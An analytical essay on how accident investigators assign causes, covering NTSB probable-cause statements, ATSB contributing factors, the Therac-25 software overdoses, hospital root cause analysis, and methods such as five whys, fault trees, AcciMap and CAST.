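The preference for abnormal conditions found in the experiments on causal judgment is a better guide to the line between probable cause and contributing factors. The jet's existing alerting system worked as designed, and the modified one existed only in simulation. But the FAA had not done the required regular reviews of the helicopter route, and controllers had been warning about helicopter traffic since at least 2022. Funk reported 85 near misses between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in the three years before the crash. Norms do not explain every classification, though. The probable cause includes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations about collisions near the airport, while its failure to carry out the NTSB's own earlier recommendations is only a contributing factor.

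Homendy acknowledged that the Board has a choice. Nelson (2026), in *Washington mid-air collision was '100% preventable', NTSB says*, quoted her opening remarks that the Board "could choose to focus on a simple moment" just before an accident. She also said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence." The statement the Board adopted that day does not go that far, since it calls the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation causal. Some readers missed this, including Mahoning Matters, a local news site, which wrote that the report did not fault the pilots of either aircraft. The members had put the crew third in a long paragraph, and the site evidently gave that placement more weight than the word "causal".

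### From crew error to institutions

The Washington statement names the FAA before the crew, but older statements tended to name the crew first. In 1997 a Korean Air jumbo jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The board said the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It listed as a contributing factor that the FAA had deliberately restricted a ground-based system that could have warned that the aircraft was too low.

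The change was gradual. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, a consultancy's blog post, scored major NTSB aviation reports from 2016 to 2021 by whether their probable causes blamed individuals. The total was 8.5 out of 17 in May 2021. The scoring is crude (a report that praised a crew earned minus one), but the post also quotes each probable cause, which is more informative. The last of the 17 reports covered a collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska. Its probable cause began with the inherent limits of expecting pilots to see and avoid each other, an idea that reappears in the Washington statement. The Air Current found another precedent in the report on the door plug that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in January 2024. Four bolts were missing, but the NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and the FAA's ineffective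 enforcement, as the probable cause.

One case in Aerossurance's list shows that the board's vote can change the stated cause. A medical helicopter crashed at Frisco, Colorado, in 2015 after taking off without hydraulic pressure. The draft probable cause listed the pilot's actions first. Robert Sumwalt, a board member who later became chairman, objected that this "points to the last person who made the last mistake." After a long debate, the members adopted a statement that named the preflight hydraulic check, which had depleted the pressure, and the lack of a noticeable warning. They moved the pilot's actions to the contributing factors.

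The NTSB did consider organisations in the earlier period. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway of NASA and Johnson of the University of Glasgow tested the common complaint that investigators stop once they have somebody to blame. They took all 114 major NTSB reports adopted from 1996 to 2004, across six kinds of transport, and each independently split the causal statements into individual causes. They sorted the causes into nine categories and then into four groups: individuals, organisations, equipment and other.

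Organisations accounted for about half of all the causes and individuals for just under a third. Depending on the coder, 15 or 16 reports cited individuals but no organisation, and 33 or 40 cited organisations but no individual. The coders' totals were close, and they put doubtful cases under human error, which worked against their own conclusion. Of the transport modes, aviation supported that conclusion least. Of the 30 aviation reports, 70% or 73% cited individuals, 63% cited organisations, and nine cited individuals alone.

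These totals combine probable causes with contributing factors, so they show whether a report mentioned organisations but not how prominently. The paper separates the two in detail only for the 21 highway accidents. Regrouping those figures gives individuals about half of the probable causes (50% or 47%) and about a fifth of the contributing factors, while organisations account for 34% or 39% of the probable causes and about half of the contributing factors. Johnson and Holloway found a similar pattern in Canadian aviation reports, where wider systemic issues were more likely to appear as contributory causes than as primary ones. Investigators were therefore looking at organisations well before 2026, but they usually classed what they found as contributory rather than as the main cause.

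The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in 2003 on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and its seven astronauts, avoided that ranking by naming both a physical cause and organisational causes. The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch and breached the heat protection on the left wing. The organisational causes lay in the shuttle programme's history and culture, including years of tight resources and schedule pressure, and the board wrote that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The two kinds of cause answer different questions, so the board did not have to treat either as a lesser factor. The physical cause was easier to check. Engineers fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole in it, but nobody could rerun the programme with a different culture, and the same organisation had completed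 dozens of flights safely.

### How probable a probable cause must be

A party can also contest the standard of proof. In September 1994 USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Investigators suspected that the rudder had swung fully to one side, and they had to establish whether a fault or a pilot had moved it.

Boeing, a party to the investigation, argued that the Board could not name a probable cause without "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence. It took those words from the Board's 1992 report on United flight 585, another 737, which had crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991. The Board had declined in that report to choose between a control malfunction and a severe atmospheric disturbance. Boeing considered four scenarios for flight 427 and concluded that the evidence supported none of the three involving a rudder fault. It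 conceded that there was no conclusive evidence for the fourth, a sustained rudder input by the crew, but called it plausible and said the Board had to consider it seriously. That scenario also failed Boeing's standard, so the consistent result would have been no probable cause. Boeing did point out that the Board could still issue recommendations without one.

The Board did not accept the argument. In 1999 it decided that the rudder had "most likely" moved the wrong way because part of a control valve had jammed and another part had travelled too far, which was one of the scenarios Boeing had rejected. Two years later it revised its report on flight 585 to give the same explanation. Boeing had an obvious interest in a demanding standard, because its own valve was the main suspected cause, but it had found a real inconsistency. The Board had described one cause as nearly certain and the other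 as only likely. The NTSB's investigators' manual, as quoted in ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), describes probable cause as what "most probably caused the accident to occur." That could mean more likely than not, or only more likely than any other explanation.

### Reports without a probable cause

Other countries can avoid the problem. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating aviation accidents, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes blame and liability. It calls for "causes and/or contributing factors", so a board may use either term or both. Indonesia's investigators, for example, listed only contributing factors in their report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. The accompanying manual, quoted by Aerossurance, keeps the usual distinction between the two terms and directs investigators who list causes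 to include both immediate and deeper ones.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) lists contributing factors without ranking them. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a factor as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the harm would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more. The third condition lets investigators test each link in a causal chain separately instead of connecting every factor directly to the accident.

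The ATSB illustrates the difference with a shift roster and a ship that ran aground. Suppose the roster probably made an officer tired, tiredness probably made him miss a turn, and the missed turn probably put the ship aground. If each link has a likelihood of 70% and there is no other route from the roster to the grounding, the likelihood for the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If a court asked whether a different roster would more likely than not have prevented the grounding, the answer would be no. Under the ATSB's test, each link is likely enough to pass, so the roster is a contributing factor. The bureau accepts that a factor's relationship to the accident weakens as the chain gets longer, but it considers the test worthwhile because a bad roster can put other ships aground and the factors furthest from an accident are often the most useful to fix.

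In its 2008 report, the ATSB gave several reasons for refusing to name a most important factor. The choice depends on the chooser's purpose, parties with money or reputations at stake will push for a factor they weren't responsible for, and readers will blame whichever factor is chosen. As a warning, it cited RAND Corporation researchers who had found that people on all sides of US air-crash litigation called the NTSB's findings the "roadmap to liability". US law bars the Board's reports from evidence in damages suits, but lawyers can still use them to work out whom to sue and what to argue.

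The approach has had critics. Four researchers objected to the ATSB's report on a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a runway at Bangkok in 1999. They thought it gave too little weight to a critical act, the captain's cancelling of a decision to abandon the landing, and so distorted the other findings. The ATSB replied that this was one of five crew actions that had contributed. Investigators could not find out why the captain did it, but they traced the other four actions to conditions that might cause future accidents, and the ATSB said substantial safety improvements had followed. This is a good defence of the recommendations, but it doesn't fully answer the question of which action mattered most.

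Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, raised a different objection after a fatal crash at Lockhart River in Queensland. It told the coroner that the 66% standard might be too low and that the ATSB's model encouraged speculative attempts to link organisations such as CASA to accidents. CASA was defending itself, and it later agreed that testing link by link was preferable when prevention was the only aim. The ATSB says that most of its investigations find no problems at the higher organisational levels. A rail engineer and a solicitor made the opposite complaint in a paper covered by Rail Express' *Report questions ATSB's intent*. They argued that the bureau hides behind its no-blame policy and hesitates to name fair or even obvious causes of derailments.

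### Keeping or dropping the word

Reformers have proposed either broadening causal statements or dropping them. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review requested by the NTSB's chairman, recommended "expanding the statement of causation." The Washington statement, with its four grades of wording and five contributing factors, already does much of this. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants to go further. Its *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023) argued that the word "cause" tends to oversimplify an accident, and that Annex 13 and all reports under it should say "contributing factors" instead.

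In 2019, Straker, Malmquist and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom Homendy quoted at the Washington meeting, objected to the concept of cause as well as the word. They argued that looking for causes leads investigators to follow a chain of events to somebody's mistake, when they should be explaining why the system's controls failed to prevent the harm. Leveson's method, CAST, starts from those controls. If the three are right, replacing "cause" with "contributing factor" changes little, because an investigator can list factors and still treat them as a chain of events.

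The best argument for keeping an adopted statement is that it forces a decision. Members have to commit publicly to specific wording, which opponents can then attack, as Sumwalt did over Frisco. An unranked list of ten conditions would have let the FAA point to the helicopter crew and the Army point to the FAA. But recommendations also force a decision, and they are addressed to someone who can act. After the Washington collision, the FAA restricted the airspace immediately. It removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the Board's urgent recommendations and more than ten months before the members voted to put that route first in the probable cause.

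## What happens after a failure is blamed on one cause

The FAA acted on the Washington helicopter route before the NTSB had named a cause. By contrast, the maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, settled on a cause after an overdose in 1985 and fixed that problem. The company told hospitals that the machine was now far safer, but four more overdoses followed.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the six known overdoses from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how the company developed and managed its software.

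### The machine and the first overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam with about 100 times the current used in electron treatment, because the filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It had one position for electrons, one for X-rays and a third called field light. In the field light position, a mirror and a lamp helped staff line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

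The main danger was a powerful beam with the turntable in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block the beam when something is out of place) to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number.

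The first known overdose happened in June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal treatment is about 200 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. Nobody investigated further at the time.

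Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so operators normally pressed a key to proceed. The operator did this after each stop until the fifth, which locked the machine. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. They found that one wrong switch signal could leave the position ambiguous, so they changed the design to tolerate one failed switch and added software checks on the turntable's movement. The company then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration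 (FDA), it conceded that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

Leveson and Turner guessed that the figure came from combining the failure probability of a microswitch with those of the other interlocks, a calculation that leaves out software. Even if the arithmetic was right for the switch, it was little evidence of how safe the whole machine was. If a faulty switch and faulty software cause overdoses equally often, cutting the rate of overdoses from the switch by a factor of 100,000 only about halves the total.

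The Canadian regulator, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic and the clinic's lawyer wanted more than a better switch. The regulator told AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, so that operators could not continue with one keystroke. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The consultant recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would report the turntable's position independently of the computer. The regulator and the lawyer also asked for an independent check, but AECL did not install one.

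In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment on a machine that AECL had modified three months earlier. The staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected the machine because AECL had promised a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude. The microswitch diagnosis therefore did harm itself, because it gave the people best placed to notice the next overdose a reason to rule it out.

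### Two software faults

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units prescribed. The video and audio links to the treatment room were not working that day. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him, and he died five months later.

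AECL's engineers spent a day on tests, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not repeat the procedure until Hager told him how fast to type.

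This happened because separate software routines controlled the beam settings and the turntable. After the operator entered a mode, one routine looked up its beam settings and spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first of several passes. If the operator changed "x" to "e" within the eight seconds, the other routine read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays. The software apparently did not check that the two matched. The concentrated beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, which gave a low reading that encouraged the operator to continue.

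AECL's immediate remedy was a letter telling users to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. The FDA declared the machine defective, objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard, and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts of that plan on 17 January 1987, when a second patient at Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

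The fault behind this overdose was an overflow, like the one that destroyed Flight 501. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the software added 1 to a counter on every pass through a test routine. It checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero, with the turntable still in the field-light position, and the beam came on at full energy.

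| Date | Cause AECL named or suspected | What changed | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985, after Hamilton | Microswitch | Switch design, software checks on the turntable | The editing fault, probably the counter fault, one-key restarts, no independent check of the turntable |
| April 1986, after the first Tyler overdose | Electrical problem | Nothing | All of the above |
| April 1986, after the second Tyler overdose | Editing fault | Cursor-up key disabled, fuller plan promised | The faulty code, the counter fault, one-key restarts, no independent check |
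| Announced February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose | Counter fault | Both software faults, plus a hardware shutdown circuit, a potentiometer and a hardware interlock on the turntable | Undiscovered software errors, with hardware to limit the damage |

The first three overdoses remain unexplained. An FDA official thought the counter fault had probably caused the one at Hamilton. Leveson and Turner found good reason to suspect software there, but concluded that nobody can now determine which errors were responsible.

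The Therac-20 is the most useful comparison. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his machine's fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the prescription and found that the Therac-20 had the same programming fault that had killed two patients in Texas on the Therac-25. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time. The two machines differed in other ways too, but it is hard to find a clearer demonstration of the effect of leaving those circuits out of the Therac-25.

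### What hospital studies show about recurrence

One company's conduct cannot show what usually happens after an organisation settles on a cause. Hospitals offer more evidence, because many of them investigate serious incidents with a family of methods called root cause analysis. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required it for the most serious events since 1997. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, complained that the name implies a single cause and that some of the tools, such as the "five whys", favour a simple sequence of events. But many root cause analyses list several factors, so the method's failures are only indirect evidence against single-cause accounts.

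Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital that implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. An assistant had brought the wrong lens into the operating room, where the surgeon already had the right one. The investigators blamed the presence of two lenses and a failed double check. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, started a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The investigators had named two causes, so a narrow diagnosis does not fully explain the second error. The remedies changed who chose the lens but still relied on that person and the checker not to make mistakes.

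*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017), which other writers on recurrence often cite, reviewed 302 analyses from 2001 to 2008 at one teaching hospital in New York State. The investigating teams had proposed solutions in 106 of them. Training made up 20% of the solutions, process changes 19.6% and reminders of existing policy 15.2%. The abstract counts 731 solutions and the results section 499, so these shares are best taken as a rough ranking. In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The team found the hospital's counting policy "effective as written", noted human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

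The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and retained objects, medication errors and wrong-site surgery all recurred during the eight years even though it analysed them repeatedly. Kellogg and colleagues suggested that the incidents recurred because the remedies were weak. This is plausible, since safety engineers generally expect removing a hazard to work better than warning people about it, but the study did not test it. The study also had no similar hospital without root cause analysis for comparison, so incidents might have been even more common without it.

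Later reviews have added less evidence than their number suggests. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* covered 11 studies and found none with comprehensive data on recurrence. The one study it mentions in which similar incidents came back is the New York one. Peerally and Dixon-Woods cite the same 302 analyses in *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* when they say that the method's effect on safety remains unclear. There is some evidence that the method helps. In one of the 11 studies, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84% had made things better or much better, though managers have reasons to rate their own hospital's actions favorably.

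However, *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of practice in the English health service, describes a staff survey in which 60% of those who had filed an incident report had since seen similar incidents, and only 33% thought the main problem had been solved. The survey covered incident reports in general. It is most useful as a sign of what staff believe, and it cannot show whether investigations reduced the number of incidents.

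The evidence about remedies is much firmer. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of serious incidents in three Australian states. Almost half of the contributing factors (47%) concerned the people involved. Only 6% of the recommendations were strong, meaning that they depended little on people changing their behaviour, while 51% were of medium strength and 43% were weak. One strong recommendation was to alter an electronic record so that only a senior doctor could change the criteria for an emergency call. The investigations listed an average of 3.1 factors each, although 23% listed none. Naming several factors was evidently not enough to produce strong remedies.

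*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* calls the record of root cause analysis mixed but recommends two more structured versions, one from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and one called the London Protocol. Poor results are therefore not a reason to reject every version of the method. The hospital research shows that investigators mostly propose weak remedies and that similar incidents sometimes follow. It does not establish that the remedies allowed those incidents to happen, let alone that naming fewer causes led to weaker remedies.

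### Why organisations settle on one cause

Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to keep a diagnosis narrow. A faulty switch is easier to admit than a design that leaves patients' safety to untested software. The Tyler physicist said AECL staff told him after the first overdose there that they knew of no others. But AECL knew about the Hamilton overdose, and the Georgia patient had sued the company four months earlier. None of the documents shows that AECL chose the microswitch to limit its liability, and its engineers did find real weaknesses in the switch design. Lawsuits also helped bring out the facts, since much of what is known about the operators' experience comes from sworn testimony. However, one case was settled before lawyers could question the programmer.

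Time pressure has the same effect. The Tyler hospital had patients waiting and had found nothing wrong, so it resumed treatment after about two weeks. When Peerally and colleagues wrote, hospital investigators had 60 days to finish in the UK and 45 in the US, and they risked treating the finished report as the goal. A team that has found one adequate explanation by the deadline has little reason to look for a second.

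A review form can force a team to choose one cause. In the New York hospital, the team had to give every case one of four verdicts. Two were for care that had fallen below the standard, and they attributed the failure either to systems or to an individual practitioner. No verdict allowed the team to blame both. In such cases it is easy to blame the last person to act, because hindsight bias makes that person's mistake look more avoidable than it was. Leveson and Turner noted that almost any factor in an accident can be called human error, including a worn-out part that somebody should have replaced, so an engineer learns very little from the label.

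Investigators also favour causes that their own organisation can fix, as Rasmussen's stop-rule would predict. Peerally and colleagues described teams that stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out anything the hospital cannot change. If the maker of a drug or device contributed to an incident, investigators may assign the responsibility to the hospital instead, because the hospital has no direct control over the maker. The Therac-25 clinics had just as little control over AECL. They could inspect heating pads and wiring, but AECL would not show them the source code.

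### When one cause is the right target

None of this makes it a mistake to single out a condition. Within any one overdose, the but-for test cannot rank the software fault above the missing interlock, because each was necessary. Comparing the overdoses can. Let E stand for the editing fault, C for the counter fault and H for the lack of hardware that would keep the beam off when the turntable did not match it. The overdoses at Tyler needed E and H, and the second one at Yakima needed C and H. The whole hazard is therefore

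(E and H) or (C and H) = H and (E or C).

Repairing E leaves C, and repairing both leaves the next undiscovered fault, but removing H stops them all. Blaming the Therac-25 accidents on the missing hardware protection in 1987 would have been a simplification, but it would have pointed to the right repair. FDA official Ed Miller reasoned similarly after AECL made its changes. He could not say that every software problem was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

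The argument holds only if the repair covers every route. After the second Yakima overdose, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes already planned because of Tyler would have prevented it. This is doubtful, because the planned shutdown circuit took its signal from the radiation sensors on the turntable, and in the field-light position there was no sensor in the beam. Within a month, the FDA ruled the plan insufficient and required a hardware interlock on the turntable as well. An interlock must also be independent of the software it guards against. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

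Long lists of solutions also cause problems. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven root cause analysis reports from an English mental health trust with seven produced after the trust switched to a method intended to look at the whole system. The older reports contained about 8 solutions each and the newer ones about 19, but in both groups most solutions were administrative controls, the weakest category. Reminders to follow existing policy made up 16% of the solutions in the older reports and 19% in the newer ones. Fourteen reports from one trust are a small sample, and the researchers did not measure recurrence. Still, a ward manager who receives 19 instructions has to decide which to carry out first, with little reliable guidance. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* (Bos, van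 der Laan and Dongelmans, 2020) identified eleven methods for ranking recommendations, none of which met all of the researchers' criteria.

The Therac-25 case shows how dangerous it can be to delay repairs. AECL's first corrective plan, in June 1986, had six items. After the FDA asked for more detail, AECL added twelve software changes, and the final plan of July 1987 included 23 miscellaneous software changes on top of the main ones. Most of these changes were worth making, and AECL's poor documentation caused much of the delay. But hospitals kept treating patients in the meantime, and one of them received the second Yakima overdose. Only after that overdose did the FDA have AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use until the repairs were ready. Applying a single measure immediately, whether an interlock or a halt to treatment, would have been better than delivering a complete list of fixes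 later.

A multi-factor account can also hide individual decisions. Peerally and colleagues, who are critical of the search for a root cause, thought it clearly wrong to leave out accountability when an investigation finds neglect or a blatant transgression. Leveson and Turner listed four contributing factors for the Therac-25, including "management inadequacies" and the removal of hardware interlocks. Both are accurate, but neither includes a person or a date. Someone who read only the list would not learn that a regulator had asked AECL in November 1985 for an independent check on the turntable, that the company did not install it, or that it told Yakima the following February that an overdose was impossible.

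The critics of single causes are right about Hamilton. AECL had not reproduced the failure and could not rule out other explanations, yet it used the diagnosis to reassure hospitals. It could have repaired the switch, told users that the cause was unconfirmed and fitted the potentiometer while it kept looking. The defenders of single causes are right when investigators can show that one repair blocks every known route to the harm, or when someone knew of a danger and chose to accept it on other people's behalf. In the second case, a list of factors can work just as well as a single cause if it records who decided what, and when.

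## Methods that record several causes

The simplest way to trace an incident to a cause is to ask why it happened, then ask why about each answer, for about five rounds. Taiichi Ohno made these "five whys" central to the Toyota Production System, and hospitals later adopted them for root cause analysis. Other methods, such as fault trees, AcciMap and CAST, record more of the conditions that contributed to an incident, but analysts who apply the same method to the same facts often disagree.

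### The five whys

Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, worked through a case in which a hospital patient received another patient's medicine. One team might reason that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, that it was missing because the ward's printer had broken down, and that the printer had broken down because its poor design let a label jam. Another team could trace the error to the same broken printer but conclude that the hospital does not treat label printers as safety-critical when it buys them. A third could start from two patients with similar names in one room and trace the error through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses to a culture of rushing through tasks. All these answers may be true, but the first chain would lead the hospital to replace a printer, the second to rewrite its purchasing rules, and the third to change its culture.

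The chain loses branches because each "why" gets only one answer. If every event needed just two conditions, asking "why" five times would lead to 2⁵ = 32 end points, and the chain would reach only one of them. Card's full diagram of the medication error had 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. He acknowledged that a skilled team might run two chains, which would still leave 28 pathways unexplored.

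He also saw no reason to assume that the last answer is the best place to intervene. In his example, a scanner that blocks the medicine until a nurse has checked the wristband would do more to prevent a repeat than a better printer would, although the missing check comes at the start of the chain.

Teachers often illustrate the five whys with a story about a deteriorating monument in Washington, but Card reports that much of it is wrong. In the story, staff cleaned the monument with harsh chemicals because of pigeon droppings. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came for the lights, so the solution was to switch the lights on an hour later. According to Card, the building was the Lincoln Memorial, the damage came from water, and most of the dirt came from midges that flew into the walls. Switching the lights on later did cut the midges by about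 85%, but tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back on at the old time.

Ohno held that "five whys equal one how", meaning that asking "why" five times leads to one solution. Health services have since made narrower claims for the method. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it only for a very superficial review, and NHS Education for Scotland tells staff that its goal is not to find a single root cause. Card would keep the method only for teaching.

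### Fault trees

A fault tree records how several conditions can combine to produce an unwanted event. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, dates the method to work at Bell Laboratories in 1961. An engineer (or, more recently, a language model that drafts the tree) puts the unwanted event at the top, writes the conditions that would produce it underneath, and joins them with a gate. An AND gate means that all of the conditions are required, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The engineer repeats this for each condition until reaching basic events, which need no further breakdown.

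The engineer then lists the *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of those events would make it insufficient. The formula for the Therac-25 overdoses, H and (E or C), is a small fault tree. Its minimal cut sets are {H, E} and {H, C}, and both contain H, the missing hardware protection.

With probabilities, an engineer can also compare partial repairs. In this invented example, a company's chatbot tells a customer about a refund policy that no longer exists. The basic events are:

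- S: the document behind the answer is stale (0.1)
- F: the model states the old policy as fact (0.5)
- N: nobody reviews the answer (0.2)
- M: somebody reviews the answer and misses the error (0.1 of reviewed answers)

The false policy reaches the customer if S and F and (N or M), so the minimal cut sets are {S, F, N} and {S, F, M}. A review fails to stop the error with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the top event is

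0.1 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.014,

or 14 in every 1,000 answers.

| Change | Probability that review fails | Probability of a false policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.0140 | |
| Halve stale documents | 0.28 | 0.0070 | 50% |
| Halve false statements of fact | 0.28 | 0.0070 | 50% |
| Halve "no review" | 0.19 | 0.0095 | 32% |
| Halve reviewers' misses | 0.24 | 0.0120 | 14% |

After an incident in which nobody reviewed the answer, S, F and N would all pass the but-for test and tie on degree of responsibility. The tree gives the company a reason to work on S or F first. Both belong to every cut set, so halving the probability of either one halves the total risk. Halving the probability of N reduces the risk by less, because the extra reviews will miss some errors. The company would still have to compare the costs.

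The calculation is wrong if one cause affects several branches. Suppose reviewers check the chatbot's answers against the same stale document. They may well catch 90% of errors in general, but they will pass every error that comes from the document. The probability rises to 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, more than three times the original estimate, and more reviews would not reduce it. The only minimal cut set is now {S, F}.

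A weaker connection also raises the probability of a false policy. Suppose one day in ten is hectic because policies have just changed. On those days 55% of documents are stale and 65% of answers go unreviewed, compared with 5% and 15% on other days. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.2, but that probability is about 0.024 instead of 0.014, because stale documents and missing reviews tend to occur together.

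The same error can hide a *single point of failure*, a minimal cut set with only one member. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report on what cybersecurity could borrow from aviation, argued that aviation has eliminated single points of failure, so its accidents never have a single root cause. "Never" is too strong, because redundant units with the same defect can fail together, as the two inertial units on Flight 501 did.

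Stanton groups fault trees with older methods that look for a root cause, faulty components and human error. The chatbot tree has no single root cause, so that part of the criticism seems unfair. Thomas, an MIT researcher who worked on a rival method, made the stronger objection that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components, and software errors. AECL's safety analysis for the Therac-25, for instance, left out programming errors. An engineer can add a flawed requirement to a tree only after thinking of it, and can't look up a failure rate for it.

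### Swiss cheese and AcciMap

In 1990 the psychologist James Reason proposed a simpler picture, the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes made at the time and others are latent conditions. The model is easy to remember, but a row of slices is equivalent to a single AND gate. The model also does not explain why holes line up, as when the stale document in the chatbot example makes a hole in two slices.

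Rasmussen, who described the stop-rule, proposed AcciMap in 1997 to bring the higher levels of an organisation and its regulators into the analysis. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, in *The big picture on accident causation*, reviewed 23 AcciMap analyses and called it arguably the most popular accident analysis method in the peer-reviewed literature. An analyst lists the contributing factors, places each at a level and draws arrows from each factor to those it influenced. The number of levels varies. With the usual six, an AcciMap of the 2025 Washington collision might include:

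- Government policy and budgets: nothing from the NTSB's statement
- Regulators: the FAA did not review the helicopter route
- Organisations: the Army did not make pilots aware of altimeter errors
- Local management: the tower supervisor left two control positions combined
- Events and actions: the helicopter flew above its maximum altitude
- Equipment and surroundings: the altimeter errors, and a route close to a runway approach

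One arrow would run from the Army's omission to the helicopter's altitude, and another from the FAA's missing reviews to the position of the route. The analyst would see that the top row was empty and consider whether a decision in Congress, for instance, had contributed. The analyst must also judge which row each item belongs in. The FAA regulates aviation but also runs the control towers, so another analyst could reasonably put it among the organisations.

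### CAST

Leveson, who objects to searching for causes at all, built CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) on her accident model, STAMP. In STAMP, a controller is a person, organisation or device that acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Controllers decide what to do using a mental model of the process. Accidents happen when the controls do not keep the process within safe limits, which can occur even if no part breaks.

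MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrates the method on Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The analysis, by a Comair pilot, follows these steps:

1. Name the hazard and the safety constraint. Here, the system had to prevent aircraft from operating on the wrong runway.
2. Examine the physical process. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it.
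3. Identify who controlled the process directly, then add other controllers as needed to explain why the controls were inadequate.
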